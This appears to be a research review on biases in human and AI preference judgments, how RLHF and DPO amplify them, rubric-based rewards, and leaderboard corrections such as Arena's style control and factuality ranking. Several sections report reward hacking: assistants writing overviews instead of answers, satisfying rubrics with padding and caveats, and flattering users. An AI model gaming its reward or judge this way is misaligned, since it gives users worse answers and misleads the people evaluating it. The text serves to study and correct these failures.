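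The sycophancy results show why both measures are necessary. Reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. But the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, while random choices would have disagreed on about 50%. AI judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, and they also differed sharply from people on length and vagueness.

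It is doubtful that the pairs fully isolate each trait. In the paper's example for length, the short version lists three benefits of exercise, and the long one also mentions jogging, a 30-minute minimum and a stress hormone. Similarly, a vague answer necessarily contains less information than a specific one. Rewriting twice doesn't solve this, because the extra content appears only in one direction. The scorers did disagree with people, but a scorer that chose the longer answer may have chosen it for the extra facts.

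*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including length and assertiveness, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the leading Skywork reward model were both highly susceptible to several.

### AI judges and developers

The people in those studies judged answers to questions they hadn't asked. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) instead used choices that programmers made in their own work, where each had a reason to care which code was better. It compared about 500 choices in each of three settings with the verdicts of 11 AI judges and two reward models.

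The researchers showed each pair to the AI judges in both orders and reported accuracy both overall and on pairs where the verdict stayed the same. For each setting, the table lists the judge with the highest accuracy on those stable pairs. The share of stable verdicts is estimated from the two published accuracy figures, assuming the overall figure counts an unstable verdict as an error.

| Setting | Best judge | Matches the developer, stable verdicts only | Stable verdicts | Other people match the developer |
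|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 82% | 83% |
| Requested edits | Skywork Critic | 56% | 57% | 67% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67% | 36% | 70% |

In chat, the best judge seems almost as good as a person, but it gave a stable verdict on only about a third of the pairs, and those may have been the easier ones. The figures in the last column come from 30 examples per setting, so they could easily be off by 15 points. They suggest that no judge could match developers perfectly on edits, since other programmers also often preferred the version the developer did not choose.

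These order effects are much larger than those in *Judging the Judges*. Two short pieces of code may be harder to tell apart than two chat answers, which would let order influence the judge's choice more, but neither study tests this.

To find out what the judges valued, Mittal and colleagues had a language model mark which response did better on each criterion in a list. They then ran separate regressions on the developers' choices and each judge's, and compared the weights. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of the code while developers favoured shorter ones, and judges gave less weight than developers did to details specific to the developer's problem. In completions and edits, judges gave less weight than developers did to explicit, clear code. In one example, a developer chose a completion that spelled out the starting case, while five of the eight judges with a stable verdict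 chose a more compact version that left it implicit.

Although this is a regression rather than a counterfactual test, it is good evidence that the judges and developers choose differently, because both saw the same pairs. The size of a gap is harder to interpret, because a judge that applies every criterion more consistently than the developers do will have larger weights on all of them, even if it ranks the criteria in the same order. A difference in consistency can't account for their opposite preferences on explanation length.

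### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs can also serve as training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* starts with pairs from the reward models' original training data in which neither response shows the unwanted trait. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add the trait, and the chosen response keeps its label. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs should stop treating jargon, for example, as a sign of quality. The researchers also mix in ordinary Arena votes to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

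Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but by only 3.4 on length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. With 100 questions per trait, the changes on length, structure and sycophancy could be due to chance. There is also good reason to expect some harm, because the added pairs show the trait only in the losing response. This trains the model to penalise lists, even though its scores already favoured lists about as much as people do.

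Even a reward model that agrees with people on such pairs may cause problems in training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small assistant with a leading Skywork reward model and subtracted points for each token (a word or part of a word) in the response. The responses became shorter, but the assistant became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, although its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Its confidence and accuracy didn't change when it was trained without the length penalty, so the penalty was responsible.

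They explain that traits such as length and confidence tend to occur together, so stopping one from raising the score increases the incentive to use another. A fixed set of test pairs can miss this. Two repaired reward models may give the same scores to every response in the set but different scores to responses outside it, and training moves an assistant towards responses outside the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set alone can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

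They recommend optimising at least two different assistants against the repaired reward model, then checking their answers for changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Fein and colleagues did part of this for their length repair by having the repaired reward models pick the best of 64 responses. They did not report the same check for hedging, so it is unclear whether their hedging repair would produce an assistant that hedges when it should.

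## Training experiments on how comparisons change a model's answers

A reward model that gives lists slightly higher scores does little harm as long as it only scores existing text. It can do much more harm if a developer trains an assistant on its scores, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and adding bullet points is easier than learning more about the subject.

### From a mild taste to a habit

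In RLHF, a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point while training pushes it towards high-scoring responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as a trade-off:

maximise (average reward) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different responses have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution. For two responses with scores a and b,

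new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((a − b) / β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(a − b) is the odds that a rater picks A over B. If the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before training, then with β = 1 it would learn to produce each answer about as often as raters chose it. Developers often use much smaller values of β. With β = 0.1 and the same start, the assistant's odds of producing A over B would be the raters' odds raised to the tenth power.

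The earlier tomato example used invented weights of +0.3 for bullets and −0.4 for hedging. Suppose the assistant starts by giving four kinds of answer equally often.

| Answer | Score | Share at start | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged, no bullets (Response A) | 0 | 25% | 25.5% | 4.7% |
| Unhedged, with bullets | +0.3 | 25% | 34.4% | 93.5% |
| Hedged, with bullets (Response B) | −0.1 | 25% | 23.1% | 1.7% |
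| Hedged, no bullets | −0.4 | 25% | 17.1% | 0.1% |

These raters choose an answer with bullets over one without 57% of the time, and a hedged answer over an unhedged one 40% of the time. In the exact solution with β = 0.1, the assistant uses bullets in 95% of its answers and hedges in 2%. Real training may not reach these rates, but it moves toward them.

Errors from careless clicking mostly average out, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that when many raters' judgments shift in the same way, the shift can remain in the reward model and change how likely different responses become during training.

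*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that any trait becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with exp(reward/β) across the starting model's own responses. Roughly, this means that the trait is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. There is usually little change on prompts where the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait.

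The average score can therefore be misleading. Suppose plain answers always score 0, while 90% of lists score −0.2 and the other 10% score +0.5. Lists score lower on average, and with β = 1 their share falls from 50% to 47%. With β = 0.1 it rises to 94%, because the few high-scoring lists become much more common. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. In their experiments on sycophancy, rewards often favoured agreement with the user, and this predicted how the assistant's behaviour would change.

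### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the exact solution so that a response's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so they can put the assistant's own probabilities into the usual reward-model loss:

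loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one. π(A) is the probability that the assistant being trained gives to the whole of A, and π₀(A) is the starting model's probability for it.

Before the first update the two models are identical, so the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises A's probability relative to B's. If A becomes twice as likely and B half as likely, the loss with β = 0.1 falls only to 0.63. The odds of A over B would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before the formula gave the rater's choice a probability of 90%. Making each of B's 52 words about a third less likely would be enough to produce that change.

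The loss is calculated from the probability of B as a whole. B's bullets, its "may" and its true statement about frost all contribute to that probability, and training reduces it regardless of which of them the rater disliked. The assistant can learn to keep the frost warning and drop the bullets only from other pairs.

### Length, from 2023 onwards

Response length was an early example of a trait that training exaggerates. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three sets of preference data using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, whose questions need long answers, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

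To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers compared responses from before and after training within 20-token length bands. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained normally. On the conversations, the figures were 64% for the model trained on length and 63% for the model trained normally.

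Training towards a target length must have changed more than the length of the model's answers. The length-only model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the normally trained model's. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave a longer average, 141 tokens, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

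The WebGPT preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the pairs by length removed the correlation but cut the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

More recent reward models often err in the other direction. Fein and colleagues found several that give lower scores to correct answers for being wordy, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one trait tends to redirect training pressure instead of removing the bias. Fein and colleagues also warn that a length correction can look successful on averages across many prompts but still fail when the reward model picks the best of several responses to one prompt.

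### A few hundred pairs about lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced how a preference for formatting passes from the data to the assistant. They removed every response with lists or bold text from a set of preference data, then added a few pairs that were identical except that only the chosen response had the formatting. They trained reward models on these mixtures and tested each on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

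| Share of added pairs | List version wins | Bold version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The smallest addition was at most about 100 pairs, and the largest in the table was at most about 500. Movva and colleagues changed how a reward model treated refusals by reversing up to 1,000 Arena votes, which is a similar scale.

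The percentages may overstate how fragile the reward model is in ordinary use. Only the added pairs contained the formatting, and all of them favoured it. In real votes, some people choose the list and others the paragraph, so a few hundred pairs that all favour the list would probably have less effect among thousands with mixed votes. The result is more worrying for rare features such as emojis, where a few raters could supply most of the evidence.

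The researchers then trained assistants on these reward models. Even the reward model that showed almost no preference for lists in the paired test produced an assistant that used more of them. The researchers take this as evidence that removing formatted examples isn't enough. Another possible explanation is that the assistant's lists tended to contain the content that scored well. In that case, training would make lists more common even if the format itself added nothing to the score.

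The training method also affected how much formatting the assistant used. Ordinary DPO trains on one labeled batch of responses from the starting model. Online methods, including PPO and a repeated form of DPO, keep generating and scoring new responses as the assistant changes. With the same number of requests to the reward model, the online methods produced noticeably more lists and bold text. One round of repeated DPO on 20,000 pairs had about the same effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000. Later rounds increased formatting further because each began with an assistant that already used more of it.

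Deleting every pair with lists or bold text would have removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success training a reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting, with a penalty when the quality score correlated with the amount of formatting. The win rate of lists fell from 92.5% to 53% and that of bold text from 89% to 50.5%, with little change in accuracy elsewhere.

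### Rewarding confidence when the answer is good

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards. The reward models they tested scored the same response higher when it came with a high confidence rating than with a low one, whether or not raters had chosen that response.

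Their first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It makes two copies of every response, one with a high rating and one with a low rating, and uses this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

A rater's preference for Response A should raise A's score and lower B's. The method takes less work because it needs no fact-checking, but it treats the rater's choice as a sign of correctness. If A's advice kills the tomato plant, the reward model will have learned to reward a confident wrong answer.

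The second remedy, PPO-C, keeps the reward model and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence rating, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the confidence rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A high rating raises the final score only when r is above m. If m is 1, an answer with an r of 1.5 gets a final score of 1.9 with a rating of 0.9, but only 1.2 with a rating of 0.2. An answer with an r of 0.5 gets 0.1 with the high rating and 0.8 with the low one.

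PPO-M lowered a Llama model's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with training on the same prompts with the original reward model. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Overall quality hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the Llama model scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On the harder Arena-Hard, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, respectively.

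An overconfident model can reduce its calibration error by lowering all its confidence ratings, so a lower error doesn't prove that the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On one set of science questions, PPO-M and PPO-C both cut the Llama model's error from about 0.07 with ordinary PPO to about 0.03. But the chance that a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one fell from 0.65 to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C.

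PPO-C's formula could also reward evasion. When s is 0, the adjusted reward equals m whatever the answer contains, so an assistant facing a hard question could write something useless, declare no confidence in it and still earn an average reward. Accuracy held up on the tests, so there is no sign that the models learned to do this, but most of those questions had definite answers. The running average causes another problem, because a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common baseline. An answer may beat the average only because its prompt tends to get high scores. PPO-M avoids both problems by comparing two ratings of the same response.

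Fein and colleagues' fix for hedging comes closer to rewarding warranted doubt, because their repaired reward models tended to favour a hedge only when they couldn't identify the right answer. But every hedged response in their main test still named an answer, unlike a reply such as "it may or may not survive", so the test can't show whether an assistant trained this way would learn to evade questions.

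### Rubric scores as the reward

A developer can also train a model on a list of explicit criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, usually based on a good reference answer. An AI judge then scored the assistant's responses against them. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a response met. In the other, which did better overall, the judge gave each response a single score from 1 to 10 based on all the criteria.

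The researchers trained a small model on part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on another part.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
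| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric raised scores by about eight points without a reference answer and four with one. HealthBench itself scores responses with rubrics, which probably favours models trained on them. The improvement of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is smaller, but it is more independent evidence.

None of these rewards came from a model trained on pairwise choices. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with such a model. The researchers generated two responses to each prompt and used either a checklist or a reward model to decide which was better. They then trained the same assistant with DPO on the pairs where the difference was largest. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether responses meet specific requirements, while in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval an AI judge picks the better of two responses.

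| Labels for DPO | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

The paper's title overstates its results. Checklists were the only labels that improved every score, and they did best on the tests of specific requirements. But Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Adjusting for length cut its AlpacaEval lead from 8.6 to 4.4 points, so part of that lead came from longer responses. Each kind of label did best on the tests most like it, so a developer whose users give detailed instructions has good reason to use checklists, while one who wants to win side-by-side comparisons may do better with a reward model.

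Grading with checklists helped the assistant more than relying on the large model's knowledge alone. When the same model graded responses without a checklist, the assistant scored only 70.3 on FollowBench and 28.8 on AlpacaEval.

### What assistants exploit in a rubric

Early in the checklist project, assistants sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. For the tomato question, the overview might be "This answer covers cold tolerance, frost and ways to protect the plant." The researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information.

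*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that training on rubrics goes wrong. In one, the judge gives credit for criteria the response doesn't meet. For example, if a criterion requires a response to warn about ground frost and recommend covering the plant, the judge might accept the warning alone. The researchers trained assistants with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three leading models check the criteria that each assistant had newly learned to satisfy, according to its judge. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

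The choice of judge affects the results of training even when the criteria stay the same. When Xie and colleagues trained an assistant on one set of science rubrics, its score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with one judge and to 0.594 with another. A person who checked the reference labels on the study's other rubric set disagreed mostly on softer criteria such as completeness and clarity. A rule about hedging or directness would probably be just as open to interpretation.

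The other failure is in the rubric, so a better judge can't prevent it. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three checking models preferred the trained assistant on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original assistant on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

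Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics mostly rewarding responses for including things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward inclusion and only 8.6% to criteria that reward being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be false or tedious. Adding a caveat can satisfy a criterion about safety, so rubrics may encourage the unnecessary hedging that Arena voters penalise.

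The explanation fits the results, but the researchers haven't tested it by changing the weights, and they trained only one assistant in each setting. The verdicts without a rubric also came from AI judges, which have their own biases. The same medical assistant's scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, improved until the end of training. But HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to criteria that reward including things, so it could easily miss the same faults.

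Explicit criteria therefore seem to change which traits a model can exploit more than they eliminate such traits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and lists verbosity and sycophancy among the biases. A rubric can reduce the bias, but the model will still learn to exploit whatever bias is left.

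Several groups are trying to limit this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the list the assistant optimises against keeps changing. It also tracks whether the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores is growing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

Adding criteria about what to avoid may not be enough to fix a rubric that rewards only additions. Gunjal and colleagues included such criteria in their AI-written rubrics, and removing them left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes an assistant will make. People can still read the rubric and look for what is missing. For example, a gardener who saw that the tomato rubric rewarded any mention of frost could add a requirement that the claim be true.

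## Evidence from public leaderboards and a released product

Arena, a free website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, publishes the best-known ranking of AI assistants by human preference. Voters ask their own questions and follow no guidelines, so Arena has had to decide afterwards which of their voting habits should affect a model's rank.

### Votes without a definition of "better"

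The only guidance for voters in Arena's *How It Works* is to read both responses and decide "which answer best fits your needs". In 2025, when the company was called LMArena, it told visitors that "Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!" It also argued that unpaid votes are high quality because they come from genuine interest. Unpaid voters have no financial reason to rush, but Arena doesn't ask them to check facts before voting.

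Arena discards some votes, using rules that don't depend on why someone preferred an answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes affect the ranking only if they are made before the models' names appear. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes further filters. One limits how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which a visitor tried to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped the votes of people whose choices look arbitrary.

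Voters who set their own standard can change it over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Among 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. However, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

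The change appeared in both returning voters and newcomers' first votes, so a change in who was voting doesn't fully explain it. However, the researchers identified voters by network address, which people in the same office can share. They also had labels for each prompt's difficulty and subject but not the prompts themselves, so visitors may have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed.

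The result is partly reassuring for leaderboard readers, because choices between two answers seem to have kept their meaning while voters' threshold for an acceptable answer rose. But developers can't use complaints to tell whether models are improving. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). The researchers could remove most of the drift by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models had shifted in the same month.

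### Subtracting length and formatting

In 2024 the research organisation LMSYS, which then ran the site, wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes its answer, called style control, which adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + weighted style differences)

There are four style differences: the length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS calculates each one as

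style difference = normalise((A − B) / (A + B))

Dividing by the combined length makes the difference proportional. Before the last step, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The two tomato answers, at 11 and 52 words, differ by 0.65.

LMSYS doesn't define "normalise", but it usually means rescaling so that one unit is one standard deviation. On that reading, the length coefficient of 0.249 has a simple interpretation. If two models are equally strong and format their answers alike, the one whose answer is a standard deviation longer wins with probability

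σ(0.249) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) ≈ 56%

Two standard deviations would raise this to 62%. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) are much smaller, and each would change the win rate in an even contest by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

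The regression estimates each model's strength separately, so the length coefficient reflects how results change when the same models write longer or shorter answers, not just that strong models write more. But a longer answer from the same model may also be better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

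Style control changed some ranks considerably. Models with overlapping scores can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting secondary. Length did have the largest coefficient, but Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the formatting control than from the length control. How far a control moves a model depends on both the size of the coefficient and how much the model's responses differ from other models' in length or formatting.

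Style control also uses a single coefficient for each feature, so it treats length as equally valuable to voters in every kind of answer. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects when models could search the web, and stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard.

### Cheerful answers

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 post by Arena, extended the method to emojis and tone. The AI model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every tone except negative. Gemini's instructions described a neutral tone as calm, factual and straightforward, a description that would fit either of the tomato answers.

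Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some visitors typed requests such as "Roast me", for which insults are the helpful answer. The other figures don't account for the prompt or the strength of the models either, so some cheerful answers may have won because they came from better models. Findeis and colleagues found almost no reward for enthusiasm in Arena votes from the summer of 2024, so the size of the effect probably depends on the period or the measure.

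When Arena controlled for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

### Comparisons in the middle of a conversation

People who visit a site to judge models may choose differently from people who want an answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from ordinary chats. While someone chats with a model in Scale AI's app, the software occasionally offers a comparison between that model's next answer and one from another model, with both names hidden. The conversation then continues from the preferred answer. Most participants are casual users, and about 60% have made three comparisons or fewer.

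Longer answers tended to win here too. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Answers that took longer to load also did better, even after the regression accounted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

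Scale AI controls for all three, and the ranking depends on which controls it uses, and so on a decision about what counts as style. Applying all the controls moved GPT-5 Chat from second to first and Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text without Markdown, ranked ninth with no controls, fifth with a control for formatting, eleventh with a control for loading time, and ninth with all the controls.

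The questions people ask in ordinary chats also limit what a ranking can show. Most of the questions were easy, and only 12.4% concerned coding. On hard prompts, versions of Claude that reason at length before answering beat those that don't, but there were too few such prompts to raise their overall rank.

In March 2026 Arena began a similar experiment, turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. When it added these votes to the leaderboards on May 12, Arena reported two biases. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model they had already been talking to. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias so that it no longer affects the estimates of model strength, but didn't publish the size of either effect.

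Removing the first bias is uncontroversial because being on the left doesn't make an answer better. Removing the second is more debatable, since a gardener halfway through a conversation about tomatoes may reasonably prefer an answer that continues in the same manner as the earlier ones. Arena's correction makes sense for ranking models on their own merits, but it discounts this continuity, which may have made the answer more useful to the gardener.

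### Checking the claims

None of these corrections addresses false statements that voters believe. In July 2026, Arena added an optional factuality ranking that combines the votes with an automated fact check. A claim counts as factual if credible sources on the internet support it, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

The procedure starts with a random sample of battles. Software extracts the individual claims from both responses and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, while "The current president is doing a good job" doesn't. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified answers, averages them for each response and turns the gap into a result:

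factuality result for A = σ((average for A − average for B) / T)

Arena chooses the constant T so that these results vary as much as the votes do. If T were 0.1, averages of 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B would give A 73% of a win. Arena then finds the single set of model scores that best fits both the votes and the factuality results, giving factuality a default weight of 25%.

That formula applies only when both responses make checkable claims. In all, there are four cases:

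| Which responses make checkable claims? | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both | More credit for the response with the higher average |
| Only one, and its claims are true overall | A tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | A loss for the response that made them |
| Neither | None, although the vote still counts |

Arena summarises the rule by saying that it never penalises abstention but does penalise false claims. Against a silent rival, a response can therefore lose by making false claims but can't win by making true ones. (Even a tie costs the higher-rated model a little, because it pulls the two scores together.)

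In the tomato example, Response A's only claim is a prediction about one plant, which a web search can't confirm. Response B states that tomatoes are sensitive to cold and that frost can form at ground level when the forecast is above freezing. Both statements are true, so the factuality result would probably be a tie, and B would get no credit for its warning. If B had been wrong about frost, it would have lost the factuality comparison. Arena expects the votes to correct for this, since people rarely like an uninformative answer, but voters may not notice a missing warning.

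Averaging has a similar effect when both responses make claims. A thorough answer with nine certainly true claims and one certainly false one averages 0.9, so it loses to an answer that makes a single certainly true claim, which averages 1.

### The missing rule for hedged claims

Arena's post doesn't explain what happens to a claim that contains "may" or "probably". Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is probably Sydney, when it is Canberra. The extraction software could handle the hedge in at least three ways, and each would give developers a different incentive.

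If the software removes "probably" from a false claim, the claim counts as just as false as one stated flatly, so hedging doesn't reduce the model's penalty. If it keeps the hedge, the checker has to judge a statement about likelihood, and vague ones will nearly always pass, such as "Your plant may die", which is true of every plant. If the software skips hedged claims as ambiguous, the response may count as making no claim, and a developer could protect a model from the penalty by having it hedge everything.

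OpenAI's Model Spec treats a hedged error as less harmful than a confident one. To match that, the penalty would have to depend on how confident the response sounded. Arena says the factuality score is meant to capture "the harm of confident misstatements", but nothing in its published method measures how confident a response sounds. The calibration Arena mentions applies to the fact-checker's probabilities.

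### What the fact check found

Arena has checked more than two million claims. Models in its main text arena made about five claims per response, and 87% of them were true. As the weight on factuality increases, the scores of most of OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay the same, while those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay the same. Across models, votes and factuality scores have only a weak positive correlation.

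This supports, with far more data, Hosking and colleagues' finding that people miss errors in persuasive answers. But a model can also raise its factuality score by sticking to safe claims, so a higher score doesn't prove that it knows more. The votes also can't determine whether 25% is the right weight. Arena chose that figure to keep both unfactual models and truthful but useless ones from topping the ranking.

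### Should a leaderboard remove style?

By 2026 Arena was defending style, writing in the factuality post that rewarding it "is not an incorrect thing to do" because formatting and prose are part of communicating with people. Arena was more worried that a stylish answer could hide errors, and it argued for looking for the errors directly instead of treating style as a stand-in for them.

This is a good argument about errors, but style can also make a response more helpful. Numbered steps serve someone following a recipe at the stove better than one long paragraph does, and a ranking that cancels this difference leaves out some of the help. Directness is also a matter of style. Like other corrections for length, style control can't distinguish useful detail, such as a frost warning, from padding.

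But the fact check can't replace style control, because padding is often accurate. A response that adds true but irrelevant sentences about the history of the tomato will keep a high factuality score. Developers can also easily add length and bold text, and training can exaggerate both well beyond what voters wanted, so a ranking that gives full credit for them partly measures how hard the developer tried to win votes.

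The plain ranking estimates which model's answers people choose as written, while the controlled ranking estimates which they would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting. The plain ranking is more relevant to a person picking an assistant for daily use. The controlled ranking is more useful to a developer deciding which model to build on, because the developer can change the formatting later with an instruction. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its popularity depends on presentation.

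### Choosing the best of 27 variants

Even sound votes can produce a misleading rank if developers choose which scores the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let companies privately test several unnamed variants of a model and release only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google over three months. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

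Every measured score combines a model's strength with some luck, so picking the highest score tends to pick good luck too. Among 10 equally strong variants, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, and among 27, about 2.0.

Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected in its published reply that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, since the models were identical, but a developer could still have published the score that was higher by chance. The margins of about ±21 points imply a standard error near 11, so choosing the highest score from 27 identical models would add about 22 points on average.

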